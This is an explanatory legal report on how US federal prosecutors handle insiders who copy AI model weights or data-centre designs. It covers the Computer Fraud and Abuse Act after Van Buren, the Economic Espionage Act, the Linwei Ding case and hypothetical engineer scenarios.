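# Prosecuting insider theft of AI model weights and infrastructure secrets

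## What are model weights and infrastructure secrets, and how can an insider take them?

Insider theft of AI secrets occurs when someone a company trusts with its AI files copies them for a purpose the company never approved. The files may contain a finished AI model or designs for the chips, networks and software that produced it. US federal prosecutors treat this mainly as theft of trade secrets, which has been a federal crime since 1996. In *United States v. Linwei Ding*, a prominent example, a jury convicted a former Google software engineer in 2026. The judge then threw out the espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place.

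The material is expensive to produce but costs little to copy. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, and anyone who obtained the model could strip out its safeguards and pass it on.

### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them layer after layer using the weights, and ends with a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights start out random. During training, software compares the model's predictions with real text, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a vast amount of text. The developers then save the finished weights to disk. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the nonprofit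 research organisation RAND, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities.

Model weights are stored on disk as one or more files, which a computer can copy like any other file. The developer can encrypt these files or restrict who may open them, but an engineer who can read them in full can generally also copy them.

The size of the file follows from the number of parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, present a family of language models from Meta, the owner of Facebook, the largest of which has about 65 billion parameters. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, which gives:

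65 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 130 billion bytes = 130 gigabytes (GB)

At two bytes per parameter, Touvron and colleagues' 65-billion-parameter model takes up about 130 GB, which fits easily on a portable drive and would take about 17 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. They estimate that training it took about 21 days on 2,048 specialised processors, or roughly a million processor-hours. Their smallest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, takes up about 13 GB. Storing each parameter less precisely shrinks a file further, usually with some loss of quality. At one byte per parameter, the 65-billion-parameter model would take up 65 GB.

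Leading models are larger than this. RAND estimated in 2024 that their weights take up terabytes (thousands of gigabytes), and a model with a trillion parameters would fill two terabytes at two bytes each. This size helps defenders somewhat, because an unusual transfer of that volume is easier to spot or block. RAND also points out that most work with a model does not require free access to the full weights, since staff can send queries through an interface that returns answers without exposing the file.

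According to RAND, someone who gets the file needs only two more things to use it: the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is the structure that the numbers fit into, and a thief might infer it from the weights themselves. RAND estimated that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. By comparison, it cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These models and prices are old, but weights are worth stealing because running a model costs so much less than making one.

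Someone who copies the weights also escapes the developer's control. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor use, refuse requests and close accounts, but it cannot do these things to a copy on someone else's machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people holding stolen weights would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push legitimate developers towards caution.

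How often this has happened depends on what counts as theft. According to the same report, there were no confirmed, publicly documented weight thefts as of December 2025, but RAND had already counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. The two accounts are compatible because a leak doesn't have to begin with a theft. One of RAND's examples is LLaMA, whose weights Meta had itself offered to researchers.

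### Infrastructure secrets

Infrastructure secrets are confidential designs and software for the chips, networks and data centres that train and run AI models. No single chip could train a leading model in a useful time, so companies connect thousands of them. Making those chips work as one machine is a hard engineering problem, and a company that has solved it well has good reason to keep its solution secret. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against Ding outlines Google's solution.

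The chips come in two kinds. Google buys graphics processing units (GPUs) from another company, and designs its own tensor processing units (TPUs). A TPU has four main components:

- the TensorCore, which does most of the processing
- a unit for sparse computation, meaning calculations in which most of the values are zero
- an interface to high-bandwidth memory
- an interconnect through which the chip communicates with other TPUs

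Google mounts several TPUs in a custom machine, installs the machines in racks, and links the racks.

Chips that share a training job must keep exchanging partial results, so a slow network leaves expensive hardware idle. Google addresses this partly with a custom SmartNIC, a network card that takes over networking work from a server's main processor. The card contains a proprietary component for moving large amounts of data across the network with little delay.

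Different layers of software manage resources inside a TPU, handle communication between chips, and assign groups of chips to jobs. Prosecutors describe one component, the Cluster Management System, as the "brain" of the data centres. It organises and prioritises tasks and sends them to the hardware. A rival with the same number of chips but worse software would get less computing done.

Infrastructure secrets are usually specifications, design documents and source code, which are far smaller than a weights file. Access to them is also harder to restrict, because engineers must read a system's design to build it, whereas a company can keep weights on a few guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) studies the techniques and design know-how behind AI systems, which overlap with infrastructure secrets where they concern running models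 efficiently. It found this knowledge scattered across developers' hard drives, documentation, messages and people's memories.

The two kinds of material also differ in their value to a thief. Stolen weights can be used immediately, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe, whereas know-how can help build many models. That makes some know-how more valuable than any single model, though only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A small start-up with a stolen design for a ten-thousand-chip cluster would still need the chips, but it might sell the design to a richer company or use part of it to fix a particular weakness.

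### Copying by people who have permission

Copying a weights file leaves the original in place, so the owner can keep serving customers with the model and may not learn of the theft for months. The owner has nonetheless lost exclusive possession of the weights. This loss is harder to reverse than the theft of a laptop, which police can return, because it is hard to prove that every copy of a file is gone.

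This kind of copying also differs from ordinary theft because the copier may have been allowed to open the file. Ding's job was to work on the software in Google's data centres, and the Department of Justice alleges that Google had authorised him to access confidential information about the data centres. The alleged wrong was what he did with that information afterwards.

In this report, an insider is anyone to whom the owner has given access. Most insiders are just doing their jobs. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes one definition of *insider* that covers anyone with authorised access and another that covers only those who use their access in an unapproved way. The wider meaning is more useful here because it leaves open whether the person misused their access, which a court has to decide.

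Insiders include employees, contractors and approved outside users. An outside engineer hired to maintain a company's servers may see as much as an employee does. A university researcher who receives a model's weights on agreed terms is an approved outside user. An intruder is someone to whom the owner gave no access. A hacker who logs in with an employee's stolen password is therefore an intruder, even though the computer registers a valid user.

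It is harder to say whether former employees are insiders. Carnegie Mellon University's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) counts anyone who has *or had* authorised access. This definition suits security teams, which have to worry about accounts that nobody closed, but for a prosecutor the timing matters more. An engineer who made copies while employed and kept them after resigning took them as an insider, while one who gets back into the network after the company has withdrawn permission looks much more like an intruder.

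According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the product of a US research programme on AI security, an external attacker must get past a company's security perimeter, whereas an insider already has legitimate credentials and knows the systems. An insider who can open a file may be able to upload it to a personal account, copy it to a drive, paste its contents into another document or photograph the screen. An insider can also memorise a sufficiently compact idea. RAND notes that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, unlike 130 GB of weights.

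Outsiders can also work through employees, who still count as insiders. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights includes bribing employees, extorting them and getting a candidate hired at the company.

Insiders' share of the total risk is difficult to estimate. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who disagreed about much but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Gardner and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which organisations attributed 20 percent of electronic crime events to known or suspected insiders. That figure covers many industries and predates today's AI companies, so it is only a rough guide. Companies also presumably fail to notice some copying.

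### The two main federal statutes

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, the main federal anti-hacking statute, punishes people who access computers without authorisation or exceed the access they have. It seldom applies to employees who copy files they were entitled to open.

The Economic Espionage Act (EEA), 18 U.S.C. §§ 1831 to 1839, makes it a crime to steal trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Section 1832 covers theft of trade secrets whether or not a foreign state is involved. Section 1831 covers economic espionage, where the defendant must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent.

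### How a federal criminal case proceeds

Some federal cases begin with a **complaint**, which a Department of Justice handbook describes as a sworn statement of facts that a prosecutor files before a magistrate judge. The facts must establish probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the suspect committed a crime. A complaint lets the authorities act quickly, for instance to arrest someone who is about to leave the country.

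For a felony, prosecutors then need an **indictment**, unless the defendant waives the requirement, as the Department of Justice's *Steps in the Federal Criminal Process* explains. A grand jury, a panel of citizens, reviews the prosecutor's evidence and decides whether it is strong enough for a trial. The indictment divides the accusations into numbered counts, each charging a separate offence. It proves nothing by itself. If prosecutors later want to add or change charges, they can return to the grand jury for a **superseding indictment**, which replaces the earlier one. The superseding indictment against Ding has fourteen counts, seven for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage.

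The defendant then enters a plea. More than 90 percent of federal defendants plead guilty, according to the federal judiciary's guide *Criminal Cases*, many in return for fewer charges or a recommendation of leniency. Contested trials like Ding's are therefore unusual, and judges rarely get to decide how a statute applies to new facts.

At trial the government must prove each element of an offence beyond a reasonable doubt, and the defendant does not have to prove anything. The jury returns a **verdict** on each count, so it can convict on some and acquit on others. If the jury finds the defendant not guilty on a count, the government may not appeal or bring that charge again in federal court.

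After a guilty verdict, the defence may ask for a **judgment of acquittal**, which is a judge's ruling that the evidence was too weak for any rational jury to convict. The judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the government and may not substitute a personal view of the facts. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge in Ding's case granted such a ruling on the espionage charges but refused it on the theft charges. The government can appeal when a judge overturns a guilty verdict in this way, because a higher court could restore the verdict without a second trial.

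The judge also decides the **sentence** on any surviving counts, after considering federal sentencing guidelines, the trial evidence and information from both sides. The sentence may include prison, a fine paid to the government and restitution paid to victims. Any **appeal** then goes to a higher court, which reviews the record for legal errors and does not hear the witnesses again.

Only the government can bring a criminal case, so a company that discovers a theft can report it to the FBI but cannot insist on charges. The company can, however, bring a civil suit. The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016 lets owners of trade secrets sue in federal court for money or an order forbidding further use of the material. The owner generally has to show only that its claims are more likely true than not, a much lighter burden than the prosecutor's, and it can settle whenever it likes. A civil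 judgment under the DTSA cannot send anyone to prison. The same act of copying can lead to a prosecution, a lawsuit, both, or neither.

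## Why does anti-hacking law seldom reach employees who copy files they may open?

Courts now read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) as a law against entering parts of a computer that are closed to the user. An engineer whose job includes opening a company's weights has not done that by copying them, even if the company's rules forbid copying. Appeals courts disagreed on this point for years before the Supreme Court settled most of it in 2021.

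### The wording of § 1030

The CFAA offence that bears most directly on copying is 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2), which applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access ..." certain kinds of information. The broadest kind is information from a "protected computer", which includes any computer "used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication". That covers practically every computer with an internet connection, including an AI company's servers.

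The statute does not define "without authorization". It does define "exceeds authorized access", in § 1030(e)(6), and the definition has three parts:

- the person must "access a computer with authorization"
- the person must "use such access to obtain or alter information in the computer"
- the information must be something "the accesser is not entitled so to obtain or alter"

An engineer who copies weights through a company account has permission to use the computer and has obtained information from it, so the case depends on the words "not entitled". They could mean that the engineer had no right to open the file at all, or that the engineer was allowed to open it for work but not for this purpose.

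Whether breaking an employer's rule on computer use makes someone "not entitled" affects many people besides thieves, because § 1030(a)(2) requires no intent to steal or deceive. If it does, an employee who looks up football scores on an office computer may have committed a federal crime. A first offence carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, or to further another crime or civil wrong, or if the information was worth more than $5,000.

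### How the appeals courts split

The regional federal appeals courts are called circuits. Each circuit's rulings bind only the federal trial courts in its region, so courts in Chicago and San Francisco can interpret the same statute differently until the Supreme Court settles its meaning.

The Seventh Circuit took a broad view in *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006). Jacob Citrin had erased files, some of them incriminating, from his company laptop. According to Wisconsin Law Journal's *Deleting data violates law* (2006), the court reasoned from agency law, the rules that govern people who act on someone else's behalf. Citrin's only authority to use the laptop came from his relationship with his employer. The court concluded that his disloyalty had ended that relationship and his authority with it, so he had used the laptop "without authorization". The court called the difference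 between that phrase and "exceeding authorized access" "paper thin, but not quite invisible".

On this theory, an engineer loses all authority the moment they decide to sell the company's weights. Every login after that is a potential crime, even though the account still works and nobody else knows about the decision.

Two other circuits reached a similar result by relying on the phrase "exceeds authorized access". The Fifth Circuit upheld the conviction of a Citigroup employee who had used customer records for fraud. In *United States v. Rodriguez* (2010), the Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction of a Social Security Administration employee who had looked up personal details of former girlfriends and women he hoped to date.

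The Ninth Circuit, whose region includes California, disagreed. In 2009 it decided that an employee had not violated the CFAA merely by being disloyal when he emailed his employer's documents to his personal computer, allegedly to use in a competing business. Three years later, eleven of its judges took up the case of David Nosal, a former employee of the executive search firm Korn/Ferry. Nosal had persuaded former colleagues to help him start a rival business. They logged in to a confidential database with their own credentials, downloaded names and contact details, and passed them to him. They had permission to use the database, but company policy forbade them to disclose its contents.

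In *United States v. Nosal*, Chief Judge Kozinski (2012) held for a 9–2 majority that this was misuse of information, not hacking. On his reading, a person "exceeds authorized access" by breaking a restriction on access to information, not just a restriction on its use. Prosecutors had argued that the word "so" in the definition must refer to use restrictions, since otherwise it would add nothing. Kozinski thought this argument put a lot of weight on one short word, and he showed that "so" could have other meanings, such as the way someone obtains information. For example, an employee might be allowed to view a database on screen but not download it, and might get around the block and copy it to a thumb drive. That employee would have obtained the information in a prohibited way, whatever the purpose.

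The statute's history also helped Nosal. An early version covered people who used their access for "purposes to which such authorization does not extend". Congress replaced that language in 1986, and two senators said they wanted to remove one of the "murkier grounds of liability".

Much of the opinion concerns ordinary computer users. Employers routinely ban personal use of office machines, and websites have long terms of service that almost nobody reads. Kozinski wrote that under the government's reading, a worker could lawfully read a newspaper's sports pages at a desk but would commit a crime by visiting a sports website. The government replied that it would not prosecute minor violations. Kozinski was not reassured, because the Justice Department had already prosecuted a woman for breaking MySpace's terms of service after she posed as a teenage boy and bullied her daughter's classmate.

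Judge Barry Silverman, dissenting from Kozinski's opinion, thought all this was irrelevant. Prosecutors had charged Nosal under the CFAA's fraud provision, § 1030(a)(4), which requires intent to defraud, and people who do puzzles at work have no such intent. Silverman compared Nosal's helpers to a bank teller, who may handle the bank's money for the bank's business but may not keep it. The majority answered that Congress had written a single definition for the whole statute, so "exceeds authorized access" must mean the same thing in a fraud case as it does in § 1030(a)(2), which does not require fraud. That is a strong answer, since the definition in § 1030(e)(6) does apply throughout the section, and a court cannot widen the phrase for thieves without widening it for everyone else.

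### *Van Buren v. United States*

The case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, resolved the split, although it did not involve trade secrets. *High Court Gets It Right* (Ellis, 2021) recounts that he logged in to a law enforcement database with valid credentials and ran a licence-plate search in exchange for money. The man who offered him about $5,000 was cooperating with the FBI. A jury convicted Van Buren under the CFAA, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction, as its earlier decision in *Rodriguez* required.

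Both sides agreed that Van Buren had permission to use the database and had obtained information from it. They disagreed about whether he was "entitled so to obtain" it, and much of the argument was again about the word "so".

The Justice Department (2020) argued in its brief that Van Buren had access only for his law enforcement duties and was therefore not entitled to use it to get confidential records for cash. On this view, the word "so" in the statute's phrase "entitled so to obtain" covers the circumstances in which a person obtains a record. A person might be entitled to obtain a record for an investigation but not for a bribe.

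Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six of the nine justices, disagreed. She reasoned that "so" refers back to a manner of obtaining information already stated in the definition, and the only one stated is through a computer the person may use. As the technology policy blog Project DISCO explains, the majority therefore asked whether Van Buren could obtain the information through the access he had, and found no purpose-based limit in the text. In Barrett's example, an employee may take files from Folder Y but has no access to Folder X. The employee violates the CFAA by taking a file from Folder X, but not by taking one from Folder Y, even for a forbidden purpose.

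This reading does not make "so" redundant. Suppose an employee could ask the personnel department for a paper copy of a document but has no access to the folder that holds the electronic version. If he breaks into the folder, "so" rules out the defence that he was entitled to the document anyway, because he must be entitled to get it through the computer.

Barrett then explained how the two halves of § 1030(a)(2) fit together. "Without authorization" covers outside hackers, who have no permission to use the computer. "Exceeds authorized access" covers inside hackers, who have permission to use the computer but enter an area closed to them. Under both clauses, the court asks whether the user can get into the system or a particular part of it, which Barrett called a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". Van Buren could get into the database, so he did not exceed his authorized access.

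Like Kozinski, the majority also worried that if every breach of a computer-use policy were a crime, millions of otherwise law-abiding people would be criminals. Ellis mentions people who check sports scores at work, fib on a dating profile or use a pseudonym on Facebook. Barrett treated this concern as extra support for a conclusion she had already drawn from the statute's text, so the decision does not depend on how likely such prosecutions were.

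Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined only by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito (Mann, 2021, *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*). Thomas argued from property law, where permission to use someone else's property usually depends on the circumstances. A valet may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride, and an employee who may pull a fire alarm during a fire may not pull it to delay a meeting. Thomas thought that, in the same way, an officer who may search a database for police work may not search it in return for a bribe. On the danger to ordinary people, he replied that federal law already criminalizes some trivial acts, such as taking a grain of sand from the National Mall, and that discomfort with a broad statute does not allow judges to rewrite it.

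The majority replied that courts should bring in common-law principles when Congress has used a common-law term, and Congress had not used one here. The valet example shows why Van Buren's conduct was wrong, which nobody doubted. It is less helpful in choosing between the two readings, because property law has separate rules against breaking in and against misusing what the owner has handed over, and the dispute was about which kind Congress had written.

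### What counts as a closed gate

The Court did not explain what counts as a gate. In footnote 8, it declined to decide whether the inquiry depends only on technical ("code-based") barriers or also on limits in contracts and policies.

This puzzled Orin Kerr, a law professor who had urged the Court to adopt a code-based test, because the workplace rule in *Van Buren* was itself a policy and the Court had just held that breaking it was no crime. In *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* (2021), Kerr suggests that the Court settled the main idea, that the CFAA is a trespass statute, and left lower courts to work out which restrictions are real barriers and which are only "speed bumps". He finds a clue in the next footnote, where the Court linked authorisation to authentication, meaning a check of the user's credentials. In *Focusing the CFAA in Van Buren* (2021), he argues that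 only getting past such a check should count as violating the CFAA.

An employer cannot escape *Van Buren* just by rewording its rules. EFF, a digital rights group, points out that the Court refused to treat a ban on "using a confidential database for a non-law-enforcement purpose" as a restriction on access. An AI company would presumably fare no better with a rule that engineers may open the weights folder only for assigned work, since that rule also depends on purpose. A rule that nobody outside one team may open the folder does not depend on purpose, so if the company writes one but leaves the folder technically open to everyone, a court has to answer the question in the footnote.

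The most important employee case since then is *NRA Group v. Durenleau*, a civil suit under the CFAA, which lets some victims sue and uses the same definitions in civil and criminal cases. The facts appear in the court's opinion, which NRA Group, the employer, attached to its *Application for Recall and Stay of the Mandate* (2025). Nicole Durenleau, a compliance manager at a debt-collection firm, was at home with COVID in January 2021 when an urgent licensing deadline came up. She could not reach the company's systems and had forgotten a password. She gave her login to a colleague in marketing, Jamie Badaczewski, who logged in as Durenleau at the office, opened a spreadsheet of Durenleau's passwords and told her the one she needed. The next day Badaczewski logged in again and emailed the whole spreadsheet to Durenleau's personal account. Company policy forbade sharing passwords for any reason.

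The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled for the two women in August 2025 and amended its opinion that October. It held that, "absent evidence of code-based hacking" (quoted in Mondaq's *Gates Down*), current employees do not violate the CFAA by breaking workplace computer-use policies. The court compared the firm's policies to road signs telling the women to turn back at an open gate. It suggested that employers bring such disputes as claims for breach of contract, fraud or negligence.

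NRA Group objected that the Supreme Court had expressly left open the possibility that policies count, and that the Third Circuit had ruled it out. It also argued that the women's innocent purpose had swayed the judges, although purpose is supposed to be irrelevant under *Van Buren*. The second complaint has some merit. The opinion stresses that Durenleau had urgent work to finish, and if an improper purpose could not make Van Buren guilty, it is not obvious why an innocent one should help Badaczewski. The Supreme Court nevertheless declined to hear the case on 30 March 2026 (Mealey's, 2026, *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers*).

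Such a refusal is not a ruling on the merits, so the Third Circuit's rule binds only the trial courts in its own region. Elsewhere, the question in the footnote remains open. In 2021, for instance, a federal trial court in Utah wrote that hacking a password is not the only way to gain access without authorisation.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

Federal prosecutors also work under an internal policy that is narrower than the CFAA might otherwise allow. The text is in the Justice Department's *9-48.000*, a section of the Justice Manual, the handbook for its lawyers. Before charging someone with exceeding authorised access, prosecutors must be able to show that:

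- code or configuration, and not just a contract or policy, divides the computer into areas such as files, folders or user accounts
- the defendant could use some areas but had no permission to enter others under any conditions
- the defendant entered one of the forbidden areas
- the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised
- a prosecution would serve the Department's goals, which are to promote privacy and cybersecurity

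The Department also rejects the reasoning in *Citrin*, at least where it rests on a written document. Prosecutors may not argue that someone automatically lost permission by breaking a contract. But if the owner later revokes permission expressly, for example in a clear letter that the person receives and understands, the Department will treat any access after that as unauthorised.

Policies can still matter in marginal cases. The Department makes a narrow exception for a contract or policy that bars someone from particular files in all circumstances. It adds that a technical barrier need not be impenetrable, since hackers by definition get past barriers that failed. Together, these passages might allow a charge against an engineer who finds that a faulty setting has left a restricted weights folder open, knows the folder is off limits and copies it anyway. In the Third Circuit, *Durenleau*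 would be an obstacle to such a charge.

The Justice Department issued this policy on 19 May 2022. It was still in the Justice Manual in May 2026, with the same charging standards and date. But it is only guidance, so the Department can change it without asking Congress, and a defendant cannot enforce it in court. It also does not restrict companies that bring civil suits.

### Three engineers

Suppose an AI company keeps a model's weights in a folder on its servers. The access settings let ten engineers open the folder, and company policy forbids copying weights to a personal device. Asha, Ben and Carla each want a copy to sell.

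Asha is one of the ten. She logs in with her own credentials, opens the folder and copies its contents to a portable drive. The CFAA does not cover her conduct because she was allowed to open the folder, and under *Van Buren* her plan to sell the weights makes no difference. The ban on copying only restricts what she may do with files she is allowed to open. Justice Department policy also requires proof that a defendant was not allowed to reach the information, so later misuse is not enough. Google had likewise authorised Ding's access.

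The answer could change if the company used technical controls to let employees work with the model without holding the file. Suppose Asha can send the model questions through an interface but cannot open the folder containing the weights. If she defeats the security settings and reaches them, she has entered an area that was closed to her, which *Van Buren* describes as inside hacking. The outcome is less certain if she can read the file but the system blocks downloads, and she bypasses the block. Kozinski thought that the CFAA could cover an employee who did this. But his example depended on reading "so" as referring to the manner of copying, and the Supreme Court has since read the word differently. A defence lawyer would argue that Asha was already authorised to access the file.

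Ben works on another team, and his account doesn't have access to the folder. He watches a colleague type a password, logs in as that colleague and copies the weights. The CFAA probably applies to him because, although he was allowed to use the company's computers, he bypassed a credential check to enter a part of them that was closed to him. The Justice Department's policy gives a very similar example of a user who may open only his own account on a shared system but opens someone else's.

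The case against Ben weakens if the colleague lent him the password. In *Durenleau*, Badaczewski used her colleague Durenleau's login with permission, and the Third Circuit found no violation. A court could distinguish the cases, because Durenleau was asking for her own spreadsheet and Ben is after a file that neither he nor his colleague may give away. Still, a defendant in Pennsylvania would certainly cite *Durenleau*, and Ben would be worse off in California, where many leading AI companies have their headquarters.

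The case is harder if Ben could have opened the folder himself and borrowed the login only to hide his tracks. Kozinski gave this as another example of information that an employee is not entitled "so" to obtain, and the Fourth Circuit repeated the point in 2012, but neither court had to decide such a case. After *Van Buren*, Ben could argue that the folder was already open to him, and prosecutors could answer that the colleague's account was a separate, closed area. The prosecutors have the stronger argument if courts adopt the authentication test that Kerr favours.

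Carla resigned last month, and the company closed her account. She persuades a friend who still works there to lend her a login, then uses it to get back into the network and copy the weights. The CFAA applies more clearly to her than to the other two, and the leading case is another Nosal decision.

After the Ninth Circuit threw out the charges over current employees' downloads, prosecutors went ahead with charges about a later period, when Nosal's associates had also left Korn/Ferry and used the login of an employee who had stayed. In July 2016 the court upheld Nosal's conviction. Orrick's *Déjà Vu Not All Over Again* (2016) says that a person whose own access the company has revoked acts "without authorization" by using someone else's valid login. Constangy's *Court upholds conviction of ex-employee for conspiring to access company data* quotes the court as saying that such a person cannot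 avoid the statute by "going through the back door". The remaining employee's consent was no defence, because only the company could let a former worker back in.

One judge dissented, fearing that the decision would criminalize sharing passwords for harmless reasons. The majority answered that the case was about revoked access. *Van Buren*, decided five years later, leaves this result intact because a former employee with no permission to use the computer still accesses it without authorization. Carla cannot rely on *Durenleau* either, because the Third Circuit limited its rule to current employees.

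The result is less certain if the company forgets to close Carla's account and her old password still works. A court that looks only at technical barriers might find that she was still authorized to log in. The Justice Department would ask whether the company had expressly withdrawn permission and whether Carla knew it. A company can avoid most of this dispute by disabling accounts on the day people leave and telling them in writing that their access has ended.

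Apple made a similar allegation in 2026, when it accused a former engineer of entering its systems after leaving the company. If Apple could prove both the entry and that the engineer knew permission had ended, the engineer would be in Carla's position rather than Asha's.

### Why the fraud and damage provisions add little

Asha plainly meant to cheat her employer, so a prosecutor might turn to the fraud provision, § 1030(a)(4). It covers someone who acts "knowingly and with intent to defraud" and obtains something of value. But the person must also have accessed the computer without authorisation or exceeded authorised access, which prosecutors cannot show about Asha. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the fraud charges over Nosal's helpers for this reason. Where the access was unlawful, as with Carla, the fraud provision adds little to the possible sentence. Its maximum for a first offence is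 five years, the same as for violating § 1030(a)(2) for private financial gain.

The gap in the damage provision, § 1030(a)(5), is different. It does not cover loss of confidentiality, which is the harm a company suffers when an employee copies its files. One branch of the provision applies to someone who intentionally causes damage by sending a program, code or command to a computer. That branch does not require unlawful access, so it could apply to an employee with every permission. But the statute defines damage as "impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information, and copying impairs neither because the original stays in place.

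If Asha copied the weights and then wiped the server's logs to hide the copying, she might have damaged data without authorisation, and prosecutors could charge the wiping even though they could not charge the copying. *Citrin* was a damage case because it also concerned erased files.

Two further provisions can apply to insiders who help someone else break in. Section 1030(a)(6) covers trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud, and could apply to an employee who sells a login to an outside hacker. Section 1030(b) covers conspiracy, and could apply to the friend who knowingly lets Carla back into the network. Both offences still centre on someone's unauthorised access, though, and Asha needs no accomplice.

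Congress used different language when it wanted to punish the taking of information. Kozinski pointed to § 1832 of the Economic Espionage Act, which applies to a person who "steals", "appropriates" or "takes" a trade secret and does not mention computer access. Prosecutors had also charged Nosal under that section, and the jury convicted him of both computer fraud and trade secret theft.

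## What must prosecutors prove under the Economic Espionage Act?

Under the Economic Espionage Act (EEA), prosecutors must prove that a defendant took, copied or kept a trade secret without permission and with a particular intent. They do not have to prove that the defendant broke into anything. The Act can therefore cover Asha, the engineer who copied weights from a folder her employer let her open, although the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) does not.

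The EEA became law on 11 October 1996. Its two offences, theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) and economic espionage (§ 1831), share one definition of a trade secret.

### The definition of a trade secret

The definition is in § 1839(3) of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title, and it starts broadly. Almost any "financial, business, scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information" can qualify, including designs, processes, programs and codes. The information may be tangible or intangible, and the way its owner stores it does not matter. Two conditions then narrow the definition:

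- The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret.
- The information must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

Reasonable measures need not be perfect, since every theft case involves measures that failed. According to the Department of Justice's indictment of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, Google used guards, badge readers, two-factor logins, logs of file transfers and confidentiality agreements, and it limited the most sensitive files to employees whose jobs related to them. Such a limit defeats a CFAA charge against an employee on the approved list, but it helps prove under the EEA that the files were secret.

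The value condition used to depend on what "the public" knew. In 2016 Congress changed it to depend on what other people who could obtain economic value from the information knew. Suppose every engineer at three rival AI companies knows a certain way of scheduling jobs across chips. Even if the public has never heard of it, it would be hard to call it a trade secret under the present wording, because the people who could profit from it already know it.

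"Proper means" include independent invention and reverse engineering, which is working out how something functions by examining it. A rival that discovers Google's scheduling method through its own research has not stolen it. If any competent rival could easily do the same, the method may not be a trade secret.

In civil cases, the party claiming a trade secret must prove that others could not readily discover the information. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that the federal definition excludes readily discoverable information, so this proof is part of the claim. In July 2026, the Ninth Circuit (2026) threw out a $40 million verdict for Comet, a maker of components used in chip manufacturing, against its competitor XP Power because the trial judge had told the jury that XP had to disprove this essential part of Comet's claim. Criminal cases use the same definition, but there the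 government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the information was not readily discoverable.

More than one company can own the same secret. Section 1839(4) defines an owner as anyone with rightful title to the secret or a licence in it. If an AI developer licenses its weights to a cloud company, the cloud company might also be an owner, and an insider who harms either company could satisfy § 1832.

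### Theft of trade secrets

Federal courts publish model instructions that judges can adapt when they explain an offence to a jury. The Ninth Circuit's *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)* divides the offence into four elements:

1. The defendant meant to convert a trade secret so that someone other than its owner would gain economically.
2. The secret relates to a product or service that someone uses, or intends to use, in interstate or foreign commerce.
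3. The defendant intended to injure an owner of the secret, or knew that the offence would do so.
4. The defendant knowingly committed one of the acts that the statute lists.

To convert something is to treat another person's property as one's own. The person who benefits can be the thief, a new employer or a stranger. Asha plainly has this intent because she wants to sell the weights, and she surely knows that selling them to a competitor would hurt her company.

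The benefit must be economic, which could matter for someone who copies a model out of curiosity or publishes it on principle. Prosecutors could argue that the defendant knew other companies would profit from published weights. A defence lawyer would stress that this knowledge is not enough, because § 1832 requires the defendant to *intend* to convert the secret to someone's economic benefit. The injury element is different, since knowing that the owner will suffer is enough to meet it.

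The listed acts fall into three groups. The first covers stealing a secret, taking or concealing it without authorisation, and obtaining it by fraud. The second covers copying, downloading, uploading, photographing or sending it without authorisation. The third covers receiving, buying or possessing a secret while knowing that someone stole it or obtained it without authorisation. The offence does not require a computer, so an engineer can commit it by photographing a chip design on a whiteboard.

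### Economic espionage

Section 1831 covers the same acts but requires that the defendant intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. Prosecutors do not have to prove economic benefit, injury or a link to commerce. An archived Department of Justice manual, *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, treats the intent or knowledge of a foreign benefit as a mental state that prosecutors must prove in addition to showing that the defendant acted knowingly.

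A foreign instrumentality is a company, institution or other body that is "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated" by a foreign government. A foreign agent is an officer, employee, proxy or representative of a foreign government. A private company is therefore not an instrumentality merely because it is in another country.

The benefit to the foreign state can be of any kind. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction for this offense, *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, uses the phrase "any manner of benefit". It also advises judges to use the instruction where there is evidence of intelligence activity that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated. These two points are in tension, because a theft could help a foreign state without involving any intelligence service. After Ding's trial, the main issue became how strong the evidence of intent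 had to be.

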